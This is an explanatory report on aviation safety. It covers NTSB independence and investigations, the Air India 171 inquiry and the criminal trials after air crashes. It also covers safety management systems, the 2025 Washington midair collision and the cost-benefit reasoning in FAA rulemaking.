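### Separating the investigator from the regulator

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA, and moved it out in 1974. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, Congress reasoned that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" of other agencies, because an accident may expose failings in the department's own work. For example, after a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in 2024, the NTSB named the FAA's ineffective surveillance of Boeing as a contributing factor.

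The separation is incomplete, because the president nominates the board's five members. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. In many other countries the two roles are less separate. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB), for example, is part of the Ministry of Civil Aviation, which also oversees the country's aviation regulator.

### Manufacturers inside the investigation

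The NTSB issued 1,357 aviation investigation reports in 2025 and cannot employ an expert on every aircraft and engine. It therefore invites organisations with relevant knowledge to join an investigation as parties. These usually include the FAA, the airline, the manufacturers and the unions. Parties may send specialists but not lawyers or insurers. The specialists work in groups led by NTSB staff, and each group covers one subject, such as engines or maintenance records. The groups collect facts, but the NTSB does the analysis and decides the probable cause. Parties may propose their own conclusions.

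A manufacturer knows its product best and has the most to lose if the NTSB finds a defect. At the end of the 1990s, RAND researchers warned in *Safety in the Skies*, a study for the NTSB, that those most likely to be parties to an investigation were also most likely to be sued. They urged the agency to use more independent experts. Victims' families cannot be parties, so a company they are suing may learn the facts long before they do.

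Parties with opposing interests can check one another. After a USAir 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people, Boeing suggested that a pilot might have pushed the wrong rudder pedal, while the pilots' union blamed the rudder system. The NTSB concluded in 1999 that a jammed valve had most likely moved the rudder in the opposite direction to the pilot's command. This check is weaker when only the manufacturer understands the part involved.

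The NTSB can also punish a party to an investigation that breaks its rules. In June 2024 Boeing gave journalists unreleased details of the door plug investigation, and the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information.

Federal law keeps the board's conclusions out of civil lawsuits for damages, although courts can admit the factual reports that its investigators write. The exclusion reduces the parties' incentive to fight over the wording of a probable cause and leaves juries to reach their own view. The law does not mention criminal trials.

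### How many recommendations take effect

The NTSB has issued more than 15,700 recommendations across all forms of transport. It has closed more than 13,000 of them, and recipients carried out 82 percent of those. In 2025 it closed 113 as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90 percent. For aviation alone, it closed 17 as acceptable and 8 as unacceptable, a rate of 68 percent.

A single year's aviation figures are too few to show a trend. The long-run rate probably makes the record look better than it is, because it leaves out recommendations that are still open, including any that a recipient has resisted for years without finally refusing. An "acceptable" result can also mean that the recipient took an alternative action that the NTSB was willing to accept.

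Only six of the NTSB's 1,357 aviation reports in 2025 led to new recommendations, for a total of 39. But the NTSB can make recommendations before it finishes an investigation. Five weeks after the January 2025 collision near Washington, it issued two urgent recommendations on separating helicopters from airliners there, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately.

### Air India 171

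India published its preliminary report on 12 July 2025, 30 days after the crash. Shortly after take-off, both engines' fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff" about one second apart. Someone then moved them back, but the engines did not recover in time. According to Fortune's *Fuel to Air India jet engines was cut off moments before crash* (2025), the report paraphrased a single exchange from the cockpit recording, without identifying the speakers. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not.

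The Air Current, a specialist website, had already reported from unnamed sources that investigators were concentrating on the switches. Days after the preliminary report, the Wall Street Journal reported that US officials' early assessment pointed to the captain. Readers had reason to suspect a pilot from the report's paraphrase of the conversation, but they couldn't test that suspicion. Investigators could hardly have left out the movement of the switches, the most important fact they had, but they could have quoted the conversation and identified the speakers, or kept it for the final report.

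The preliminary report also mentioned a possible mechanical explanation. In 2018 the FAA had warned that the locking feature on such switches could disengage. According to AVweb's *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* (2026), Air India had not carried out the suggested inspections because they were not mandatory. It later checked its 787s and 737s and found no faults. In July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026), a minister told parliament that investigators had so far found no defect in the crashed aircraft's locking mechanism. His statement again gave the public one piece of evidence without the analysis needed to explain its importance.

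The investigation missed the 12-month target, partly because work on the engines was unfinished. *Final report on Ahmedabad plane crash will be ready* (Lalitha, 2026) quotes an unnamed source who instead attributed the delay to heavy criticism of the preliminary report. *AI-171 Crash* (Gajara, 2026) reports that a pilots' organisation opposed releasing interim findings because they could cause confusion. In its anniversary statement, reproduced in *Ahmedabad plane crash* (Prokerala, 2026), the AAIB described the remaining work and asked people not to speculate.

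The captain's father and others have asked India's Supreme Court to supervise an independent investigation. The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026) reports that the AAIB answered that Annex 13 already makes the inquiry international, and that Indian law imposes an "absolute statutory prohibition" on giving the cockpit recordings to an outside committee or the public. Annex 13 also keeps cockpit audio from the public, but it lets a designated authority release protected records for other purposes if the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. India's rule, as the AAIB reads it, is therefore stricter.

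The government promised the court a draft in a sealed cover in early October (The Pioneer, 2026, *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed*). On 18 November it asked for another two to three weeks to follow international procedures (Mohanty, 2026, *Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages*). If investigators sent the draft to other countries in early October, the 60 days for comments would have ended in early December. The final report had not appeared by then.

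### Where honest error ends

A just culture is a policy of not punishing honest mistakes while still punishing recklessness and deliberate violations. The psychologist James Reason described it in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) as an atmosphere of trust in which people report safety problems and also know which behaviour is unacceptable. He proposed a series of questions for judging an unsafe act:

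- Did the person intend the harm?
- Had they taken drugs or alcohol without a medical reason?
- Did they knowingly break a rule, and was the rule workable?
- Would a similarly qualified colleague have done the same in that situation?
- Had they made similar errors before?

Under the fourth question, known as the substitution test, the Zurich controller in the Überlingen collision is not to blame for working alone that night, because his employer had long tolerated the practice. Under the third, the Boeing workers who opened the door plug without recording it are less culpable because the instruction on removals was hard to follow, but a pilot who flies drunk has no similar excuse.

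The Colgan Air pilots who chatted during their descent are a harder case. They knowingly broke the sterile cockpit rule, but if many crews do the same, their violation is excusable under the substitution test. A common violation can still be dangerous, and it suggests that the airline has failed to enforce its rules, which is a reason to examine managers as well as pilots.

In *Just Culture* (2007), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues against a fixed line between reckless acts and others, because no act is reckless in itself. He says people judge an act reckless afterwards, usually knowing how badly it ended, so who makes that judgment matters more than how they define recklessness. In later editions he suggests first asking who was harmed, what they need and who should provide it.

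Dekker is right that outcomes distort judgement. The same cockpit conversation would earn a reprimand at most if the flight landed safely. But some acts, such as taking off drunk, are reckless whatever the outcome.

Nobody is ideally placed to decide whose conduct deserves punishment. Managers understand the work but may want to blame an employee for the company's failings, and a regulator may have contributed to the accident. Judges are independent, but they judge in hindsight and seldom know much about aviation. The best available arrangement is probably an independent prosecutor who takes advice from working pilots or controllers and brings charges only for conscious disregard of an obvious risk. EU Regulation 376/2014 protects people who report incidents unless their conduct meets a similar threshold, but it leaves national criminal law in place, so prosecutors in many countries can still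 charge someone with ordinary negligence.

### Three collisions and their trials

| Collision | Deaths | Conditions behind the errors | Whom the courts convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linate airport, Milan, 2001 | 118 | Fog, poor taxiway signs and no ground radar in service | A controller and several officials, including the former head of the air traffic agency; an appeal court cleared two airport officials |
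| Überlingen, 2002 | 71 | One controller covering two positions, with part of his warning system switched off | Four employees of the Swiss air traffic company; three managers received suspended sentences and the fourth person a fine |
| Gol Flight 1907, Brazil, 2006 | 154 | A radar display that could show an aircraft's planned altitude as its cleared one | Two controllers, and the two American pilots of the business jet that hit the airliner |

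The controller at Überlingen never stood trial. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him.

The Swiss verdict fits Reason's approach best, because the court punished people who had time to consider staffing and maintenance. The Italian courts convicted managers as well as a controller. In the Gol case the courts convicted only front-line staff, although they had not caused the misleading display and convicting them could not correct it. Still, a manager's distance from the accident does not prove guilt, as the Linate acquittals illustrate.

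### Air France and Airbus

On 21 May 2026 a Paris appeal court found Air France and Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 crash of Flight 447. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026), and fined each the maximum of €225,000.

A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023. It found some imprudence but no indisputable causal link with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped at that trial, but then appealed against the acquittal. On appeal, they cited poor training and a failure to follow up earlier faults in the speed sensors. Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court, so the guilty verdict is not final.

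Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) contrasts the court's wide chain of causes with the official investigation's focus on the pilots. Some of this difference arises because an investigator can list a contributing factor even if the crash might have happened without it, whereas a conviction needs a firmer link between the fault and the deaths.

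It is hard to hold the companies solely responsible when a pilot kept pulling the nose up during a stall warning. But there is good reason to judge them more strictly than the crew, because they had known about sensor problems before the flight, while the crew had only minutes to work out what was happening. The fines equal only a few minutes of either company's revenue, so any deterrent effect must come from the damage to their reputations.

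### The criminal case against Boeing

US prosecutors charged Boeing with fraud instead of manslaughter, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about the 737 MAX's MCAS software. The sequence of events below is based on the US Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* and later court rulings.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Prosecutors charge Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agree to defer the case; Boeing admits the facts |
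| May 2024 | The Justice Department decides that Boeing broke the agreement by failing to run a proper anti-fraud programme |
| December 2024 | Judge Reed O'Connor rejects a deal under which Boeing would plead guilty |
| May 2025 | The department agrees not to prosecute |
| November 2025 | O'Connor dismisses the charge |
| March 2026 | A federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, rejects the families' challenge |
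| May 2026 | The same court refuses to rehear the case |

Boeing's 2025 deal was worth about $1.1 billion. The Spokesman-Review lists a fine of $243.6 million and $444.5 million for victims' families. Most of the rest was for Boeing's own safety and compliance work, which PBS's *Boeing won't face criminal charge over 737 Max crashes that killed hundreds* (2025) also describes. The fine was more than 900 times Airbus's, but it roughly equals what Boeing stood to lose under the simulator-training clause in its contract with Southwest. A fine of that size is a weak deterrent if a company expects to escape detection some of the time.

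In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, O'Connor agreed with the objecting families that the deal did not secure the accountability needed to protect passengers. The deal let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant, although the government had earlier insisted on an independent monitor. Because Boeing had already admitted every element of the crime, he also rejected the argument that prosecutors might lose at trial. He dismissed the charge anyway, since precedent did not allow him to replace the prosecutors' view of the public interest with his own.

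The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the Justice Department had consulted the families adequately in 2025, and that the court had no power to review the dismissal itself. It found their challenge to the 2021 agreement moot because Boeing's breach had ended it. The families' lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023. His complaint is a strong one, because the district court had found that prosecutors violated the families' right to be consulted in 2021, yet no court ever gave them a remedy. The latest ruling is the Fifth Circuit's refusal to rehear the case, reported in Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

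The only person to stand trial was a Boeing technical pilot, whom a jury acquitted in 2022. His main defence was that he was a scapegoat for the company.

### Does prosecution silence witnesses?

In 2006 the Flight Safety Foundation and other aviation bodies issued a joint resolution against criminal prosecution after accidents, except for sabotage and wilful or especially reckless conduct. They argued that people who fear prison will not speak openly to investigators, and that losing their information could lead to more deaths than punishment prevents. Punishment also does little to deter mistakes, because people don't make them on purpose.

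Victims' families reply that an investigation explains a crash without holding anyone to account. Naoise Connolly Ryan, after whom the Fifth Circuit case is named, lost her husband in the Ethiopian crash. In August 2026, more than seven years after the crash, she heard Boeing accept full responsibility for it in a public courtroom for the first time, according to Finn (2026), in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*. O'Connor said in 2023 that Boeing's offence might be the "deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history", according to TribLive. Some families, however, supported the 2025 deal.

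Two cases from air traffic control offer some evidence on how the threat of punishment affects reporting. Dutch prosecutors charged three controllers after a Delta airliner had to abandon its take-off at Amsterdam in 1998 because another aircraft was crossing the runway. According to Bert Ruitenberg, a Dutch controller, incident reports then fell by about half. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to protect controllers who reported incidents. Its air traffic service received 980 reports in the following year, compared with 15 the year before.

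Incidents cannot have become 65 times more common in Denmark, so controllers must have become far more willing to report. But the new law also made reporting compulsory and penalised silence, which could explain part of the rise. The Dutch figure comes from one organisation and one case. Both results support protecting individuals who make honest mistakes, but they don't show what happens when prosecutors charge only a company.

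Charging a company threatens its employees less directly than charging them individually, and a company is better able than a tired air traffic controller to weigh the risk of punishment in advance. Employees may still fear that prosecutors will use what they tell safety investigators against them or their employer. Annex 13 reduces that fear by restricting the use of witness statements outside the safety investigation. Prosecutors then have to gather their own evidence, as the Justice Department did in its two-year investigation of Boeing.

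## Turning safety data into action

Regulators want airlines, manufacturers and air traffic services to use a formal safety management system (SMS) to find and reduce hazards before they cause a crash. But an SMS can fail. The FAA's air traffic organisation had one when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025.

### One hazard through the cycle

An SMS has four parts: policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. Suppose an airline's flight recorders show that 60 of its 3,000 landings at a mountain airport last year followed an approach that was too fast.

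In its safety policy, the airline makes a senior executive accountable for dealing with problems found in safety data. It also promises not to punish pilots for honest mistakes, so they are willing to explain what happened.

In risk management, staff look for the cause and estimate how likely and how serious the result could be. The pilots explain that controllers keep them high until late, so they have to descend steeply and they pick up speed as a result. The worst likely result is an aircraft running off the end of the runway. The airline asks the controllers for an earlier descent and tells crews to abandon any approach that is still too fast at 1,000 feet. It also has to consider whether the remedy creates a new hazard, since abandoned approaches mean more low flying near high ground.

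Assurance means checking the result. If only 15 of the next 3,000 approaches are too fast, the remedy seems to work, but if 55 are, staff have to look for another one. Promotion covers training and communication. The airline tells crews why the procedure changed and that their reports led to the change, which gives them a reason to keep reporting.

### From ICAO to the factories

Canada was the first country to require commercial airlines to have a safety management system (SMS), according to Vertical's *When Safety Management Systems Fail*. In 2013 ICAO brought its safety management requirements together in Annex 19, which covers airlines, airports, air traffic services, and companies that design or build aircraft.

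The United States followed in stages. A 2015 rule gave airlines three years to set up an SMS. In 2024 the FAA extended the requirement to charter and air-tour operators, and to manufacturers that hold both the design and production approval for the same product. The requirement did not yet cover Boeing when the door plug blew out in January 2024. The FAA's air traffic organisation runs its own SMS under internal orders, and another FAA office oversees it.

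### Checking rules or checking management

Under prescriptive oversight, the regulator requires specific measures, such as smoke detectors in a cargo hold, and inspectors check that the company has taken them. Such rules are easy to enforce, but they cover only the hazards that somebody has already thought of. An inspector with a checklist might find nothing wrong at the airline with the fast approaches.

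Under risk-based oversight, the regulator judges how well a company manages its hazards and sends inspectors where the risk seems greatest. *SMS in the Airline Industry* quotes Britain's Civil Aviation Authority as saying that its oversight focuses on how effective an organisation's safety management system (SMS) is. Effectiveness is harder to judge than whether a smoke detector is installed, and a company with good paperwork may look safer than it is.

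Critics also fear that regulators will use the SMS as a reason to inspect less, and a Canadian accident gives this fear some support. In August 2013 an overloaded Buffalo Airways DC-3 lost an engine after leaving Yellowknife and landed short of the runway. Canada's accident investigators found that the regulator had focused almost entirely on the airline's SMS processes rather than on checking whether it followed the rules. This suggests that an SMS should add to ordinary inspections, not replace them.

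### Does an SMS make flying safer?

There is limited evidence that safety management systems (SMS) are effective. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a review for Australia's accident investigator that found 2,009 articles on the subject. The great majority failed the review's criteria, which included a clear research question about whether an SMS, or part of one, was effective. Vertical also found few studies linking SMS to lower accident rates, although many companies speak well of it.

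Some researchers measure attitudes instead. Hsin Lin (2012), in *Modeling the important organizational factors of safety management system performance*, surveyed flight crews and found that an SMS had strengthened safety culture. Crews' loyalty to the company also predicted how well they thought the SMS performed, so some may have rated it highly out of loyalty.

Others measure the safety management system itself. *Assessing and Advancing Safety Management in Aviation* describes an EASA questionnaire based on an earlier survey of air traffic services, which covered 26 topics. A high score on such a questionnaire is evidence that an organisation has the right processes, but not that it has fewer accidents. Pierobon (2026), in *SMS*, calls implementation only the first stage and argues that the real test is whether the processes lead to decisions and improvements.

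That is a better test than counting documents, but it also lets defenders of SMS explain away any accident by saying that the organisation that missed the hazard had no working SMS. A fair study would have to rate each organisation's SMS before knowing its accident record.

### Ten fatal accidents, then four

Even a fair study would have few accidents to work with. ICAO counted 10 fatal accidents in 2024 and 4 in 2025, a fall of 60 percent. Traffic was similar in the two years. If the underlying risk was the same too, and accidents follow the Poisson model for rare independent events, each of the 14 accidents was equally likely to fall in either year, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4, in either direction, is:

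2 × (1 + 14 + 91 + 364 + 1,001) ÷ 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.18

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways that 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the 14 accidents could happen in the quieter year. If the risk had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur about 18 percent of the time. Flying may well have become safer in 2025, but these counts are weak evidence of it. The difference would have passed the usual 5 percent test only if two or fewer of the 14 accidents had happened in the quieter year.

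A record of no accidents can mislead even more. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airlines made 944,179 take-offs and landings at Washington's Reagan airport without a mid-air collision. As with a part that passes every test, that record rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only a risk above about 1 in 315,000 per take-off or landing. The airport handled about 290,000 of these a year, so its record was consistent with a risk as high as roughly one collision every 13 months.

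### Counting what comes before an accident

Safety analysts therefore look for leading indicators, measures that change before anyone is hurt. Many of these count precursor events, such as near-collisions, which could have led to an accident. Precursor events are more common than accidents, so real changes are easier to detect. If an airport had 67 encounters within 500 feet in one year and 34 in the next, the coin-toss calculation would give a probability of only about 0.001 for a difference at least that large if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

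A precursor is useful only if it is more common where accidents are more likely. To test this, an analyst should define the event in advance, calculate its rate per flight at each airport, and see whether airports with high rates have more accidents in later years. The rate should also predict accidents better than the amount of traffic does.

Analysts need accident data to test whether precursors predict accidents. Suppose an analyst splits airports into two groups with equal traffic, one with high precursor rates and one with low. Even if every later accident happened in the high-rate group, it would take five accidents to bring the probability of getting that result by chance down to 1 in 32. Analysts can more easily test an earlier step, such as whether airports with many encounters within a mile also have many within 500 feet. They have to rely largely on judgement to estimate how likely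 a near-collision is to become a collision, because two aircraft that pass 400 feet apart are in much more danger if neither crew has seen the other.

### A gap of 75 feet

The Washington collision happened where helicopter Route 4 passed under the approach to runway 33. The route followed the east bank of the Potomac at no more than 200 feet. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at that height over the shoreline would have been about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal path to the runway. The gap was smaller farther out over the river, and the chart set no limit on how far out a helicopter could fly.

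Army pilots' performance standard allowed them to stray 100 feet from their intended altitude, which was more than the gap. Altimeter errors could add to this. The aircraft collided at 278 feet. In the 13 months to the end of January 2025, 260 of 523 helicopter flights on that part of the route exceeded the altitude limit at some point.

Three pilots from the helicopter's battalion told investigators they had assumed that the route's published altitudes kept helicopters and airliners apart, but the FAA had not designed the route to do that. Helicopters and airliners usually stayed apart through visual separation, in which a pilot who has the other aircraft in sight takes responsibility for avoiding it.

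On the night of 29 January, one controller was handling both airliners and helicopters, although enough staff were present to divide the work. He asked the jet's crew to switch from runway 1 to runway 33, a common way to make room for departures. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew that the jet was circling to runway 33, but poor reception cut out the word "circling". The instructor pilot replied that he had the jet in sight and asked for visual separation. Homendy told Congress that the instructor had probably got into the habit of answering before finding the traffic, as another Army instructor admitted doing.

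About 17 seconds before impact, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but someone on board pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of the message.

The NTSB treated the FAA's failings, rather than these slips, as the root of the accident. Its statement of probable cause, quoted in Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to an approach path. The NTSB also blamed the agency for failing to review routes and data or act on recommendations, and for relying too much on visual separation.

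### The warnings

| Source | Period | What it contained | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to their airlines (ASAP) | February 2020 – October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters | Airlines and ASIAS, the FAA's data-sharing programme |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 – March 2024 | 90 reports of close calls with helicopters | FAA air traffic organisation, ASIAS |
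| Radar tracks | January 2018 – February 2025 | 348 encounters within 500 feet on Routes 1 and 4 | FAA air traffic organisation |
| Automated risk reports | June 2022 – May 2025 | 874 reports, none classed as a near-collision | FAA air traffic organisation, ASIAS |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 – February 2025 | None near the airport | Army |

Some events may appear in more than one row, and two of the FAA's counts include time after the collision. The radar count averages 5.6 encounters a month, which implies that it has data for about 62 of the 86 months in its period.

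The warnings are easier to see in hindsight, because the 85 pilot reports were among 16,116 about the airport and the 90 controller reports were among 172,518. But searching the reports for helicopters near one airport is not hard, and the radar data did not depend on anyone's willingness to report.

### Why nothing changed

The FAA's Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment system (ARIA) might have found the danger automatically. It scores encounters by how close two aircraft are, how close they will probably get and how fast they are closing. It sends the riskiest to human reviewers, who in practice looked mainly for broken rules. Visual separation has no minimum distance, so a very close pass could be legal.

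The FAA's definition of a near-collision refers to a distance of less than 500 feet. At the average rate in the radar data, aircraft would have come that close about 200 times in the 36 months covered by the ARIA reports. Reviewers may have had good reasons to dismiss some of these encounters, but probably not all. One FAA manager acknowledged that two reviewers could disagree about whether a collision had been possible.

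Another indicator, the rate of TCAS orders to climb or descend, understated the risk near Washington because TCAS gives no such orders close to the ground, where helicopters crossed the approach. Crews received these orders on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. TCAS still announces traffic close to the ground, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not record those announcements. ASIAS also pooled all the traffic at each airport, so the helicopter problem did not stand out.

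No organisation had all the safety data. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, did not have access to the FAA's radar or ARIA data. The Army did not take part in ASIAS or monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety. Defence policy required this monitoring, but an Army official said nobody had funded it. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety.

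Most helicopter operators did not know that their helicopters were setting off collision warnings in airliners. A helicopter without TCAS gets no alert, and the FAA had no process for telling its operator afterwards. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out, so telling operators would have been worthwhile.

The controllers understood the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway. Members said they never got a formal answer, and one recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or government continuity. The NTSB could not find documents on the proposal or any reply, so this account depends on the controllers' memories.

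In 2022 the group used ARIA reports to identify three "hotspots" and asked the FAA to mark them on the helicopter chart. The aircraft later collided at one of them. The FAA refused because "hotspot" applied only to movements on the ground, but it accepted changes from the same proposal that were meant to reduce noise. The FAA could not produce records of the annual chart reviews that its own orders required.

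A former quality specialist at the tower said that managers discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad", and that she suffered retaliation for raising concerns. Other controllers told investigators they felt comfortable reporting. Both accounts may be true, since people can be free to report a problem even if no one acts on it.

The controllers had identified the dangerous location with the data they had. The main obstacle was that they could not change the route, and the officials who could were under no effective pressure to do so. Better data would have made the danger harder to dismiss.

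### What the NTSB asked for

The FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 in March 2025, six weeks after the collision. The NTSB went on to make 50 recommendations in its final report, according to its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). In a letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2026) asked the agency to:

- define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of where they happen
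- tell everyone involved in a near-collision or TCAS order while the data are still available
- carry out the annual reviews of helicopter routes, and design routes with vertical separation from approach and departure paths
- share safety data with outside operators at every air traffic facility, guided by an independent audit

It asked the Army to monitor flight data from its helicopters and find out why its pilots seldom filed safety reports. It also asked the transportation secretary to have an independent panel review the safety culture of the FAA's air traffic organisation.

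The public database is probably the most useful of the data measures, because outsiders could use it to question the FAA's judgement about a particular airport. But none of the 33 recommendations to the FAA sets a deadline for answering a proposal like the controllers', so managers could still leave a well-supported warning unanswered.

The FAA has announced a single safety management system for the whole agency. In September 2026, however, the NTSB called the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 safety recommendations unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*). One dispute is over whether to require cockpit traffic displays. In November, the National Academies warned of continuing risks at Reagan National Airport (DCA) and called for stronger safety oversight and a full study of how much traffic the airport can handle (Ryan,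 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

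## Deciding which safety rules to make

The FAA can reject the NTSB's recommendations after the Washington collision, as it has rejected many before. Critics accuse it of "tombstone regulation", meaning that it makes a rule only after enough people have died. Collision avoidance is one of their best examples. The NTSB's chair, Homendy (2026), told senators in *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation* that the NTSB first asked for collision-avoidance equipment on all civil aircraft in 1969, after a collision in Indiana killed 83 people. The FAA took another two decades to require TCAS, and did so only because Congress ordered it to after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people.

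The FAA sometimes makes rules without waiting for a crash, as it did with the special conditions for fly-by-wire aircraft. But past accidents are the best evidence of future ones, and the FAA has to weigh the cost of a rule against the deaths it would prevent. If a hazard has not yet killed anyone, the benefit of a rule against it can look too small to justify the cost.

### From recommendation to rule

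Anyone can ask the FAA for a new rule, including the NTSB, Congress, an airline or a member of the public. A major rule then usually goes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee | Manufacturers, airlines, unions and others recommend what the rule should require | One to several years |
| Drafting | FAA staff write the proposal and estimate its costs and benefits | A year or more |
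| Government review | The Transportation Department and the White House budget office check it | Several months |
| Proposal and comment | The FAA publishes the proposal and anyone may respond | 60 to 90 days |
| Final rule | The FAA answers the main comments and publishes the rule | Legal limit of 16 months after comments close, which the FAA often misses |
| Compliance | Airlines or manufacturers make the change | Months to ten years |

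The GAO found in 2001 that major FAA rules took a median of two and a half years from the formal start of work to the final rule, and about a fifth took ten years or more. Those figures leave out the time before the formal start. The FAA issued the final rule limiting hidden failures 14 years after the advisory group's recommendation.

Some of this delay is useful. Companies that build and fly aircraft can point out that a requirement will not work, and the FAA needs a good record in case someone challenges the rule in court. But the same companies will have to pay to comply with the rule, and a committee that must reach agreement gives each of them a chance to slow it down.

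### The price of the next explosion

On 17 July 1996 TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. The NTSB concluded that fuel vapour in the nearly empty centre tank had ignited, most likely because of a short circuit. Designers had concentrated on keeping sparks out of fuel tanks. In December 1996 the NTSB asked the FAA to make the vapour itself less likely to burn, for example by adding nitrogen to the tank.

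Two advisory groups concluded that nitrogen systems would cost too much. FAA engineers then developed a simpler system. The agency proposed a rule in 2005 and adopted it in 2008. Airlines had about nine years to modify their existing aircraft, so they didn't finish the work until two decades after the crash.

According to the Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses*, every proposed and final rule needs an economic analysis. To compare deaths with dollars, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts at $14.2 million. This value reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million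 to prevent one expected death.

The main benefit of a safety rule is then:

accidents prevented × deaths per accident × value of a statistical life

For one explosion like TWA 800, this gives:

1 × 230 × $14.2 million ≈ $3.3 billion

The FAA estimated that the fuel-tank rule would cost about $1 billion, or roughly $1.5 billion in 2025 prices. Whether the benefits justify that cost depends on how many explosions the analyst expects the rule to prevent.

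| Explosions prevented | Benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $0.8 billion | −$0.7 billion |
| 0.5 | $1.6 billion | +$0.1 billion |
| 1 | $3.3 billion | +$1.8 billion |
| 2 | $6.5 billion | +$5.0 billion |

The rule breaks even if it prevents 0.46 explosions, or has slightly less than an even chance of preventing one. Nobody could estimate that chance precisely. Centre tanks had also exploded on a Philippine Airlines 737 in 1990, killing eight people, and on a Thai Airways 737 in 2001, killing one, but both aircraft were on the ground. If every future explosion killed eight people, the rule would have to prevent more than 13 to break even. The FAA had also ordered changes in 2001 to remove sources of sparks. If those changes prevented half of future explosions, the nitrogen systems would provide only half the benefit.

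The discount rate and the value of a statistical life matter nearly as much. At 7 percent a year, a discount rate US agencies have long used, a crash ten years away counts for about half as much as one today. The value of a statistical life has also risen much faster than prices. *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (Gribbin, 2008) gives the 1993 value as $2.5 million, which is about $5.6 million in 2025 prices. At that value the rule would have to prevent about 1.2 explosions, so an analyst who expected it to prevent exactly one would reject it.

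The FAA's decision was reasonable, given three explosions in 11 years. The break-even number is more informative than any single estimate of the benefit, because readers can judge whether half an explosion is plausible.

### Babies on laps

US rules let a child under two fly on an adult's lap. Four children were flying this way on the United DC-10 that crash-landed at Sioux City in 1989, and one of them died. In 1990 the NTSB asked the FAA to require a restraint for every child. The FAA declined, most firmly in 2005, arguing that families who had to buy another ticket might drive instead, and that more people would die on the roads than the rule would save in the air.

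Thomas Newman, Brian Johnston and David Grossman, three medical researchers, tested this argument in 2003. They estimated that restraints would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in the United States. If more than about 5 to 10 percent of the affected families switched to driving, the extra road deaths could exceed the deaths prevented.

The NTSB objected that the FAA had not shown that families would switch to driving, and that road deaths had not clearly risen in the past when people flew less. The first objection is fair, but the second is weak because a few extra deaths would be impossible to detect among the tens of thousands on American roads each year.

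The FAA had a good economic case against the rule even if no family switched to driving. The researchers estimated that the rule would prevent one death for every 6.4 million family round trips. At $14.2 million per death, the rule would be worth about $2.20 a trip, far less than the price of a seat. The NTSB's better argument is about fairness, which a cost-benefit calculation leaves out. Everyone else on board must wear a seat belt during take-off and landing, and a baby cannot choose to accept the risk.

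### ADS-B In

The dispute over cockpit traffic displays has lasted even longer than the one over fuel tanks. In 2007 the FAA proposed requiring aircraft in busy airspace to broadcast their positions (ADS-B Out), but not to carry equipment that receives the broadcasts (ADS-B In).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2008 | The NTSB tells the FAA that leaving out ADS-B In is a mistake |
| 2012 | Congress orders the FAA to start work on a rule requiring ADS-B In at the busiest airports and in the busiest airspace by 2020 |
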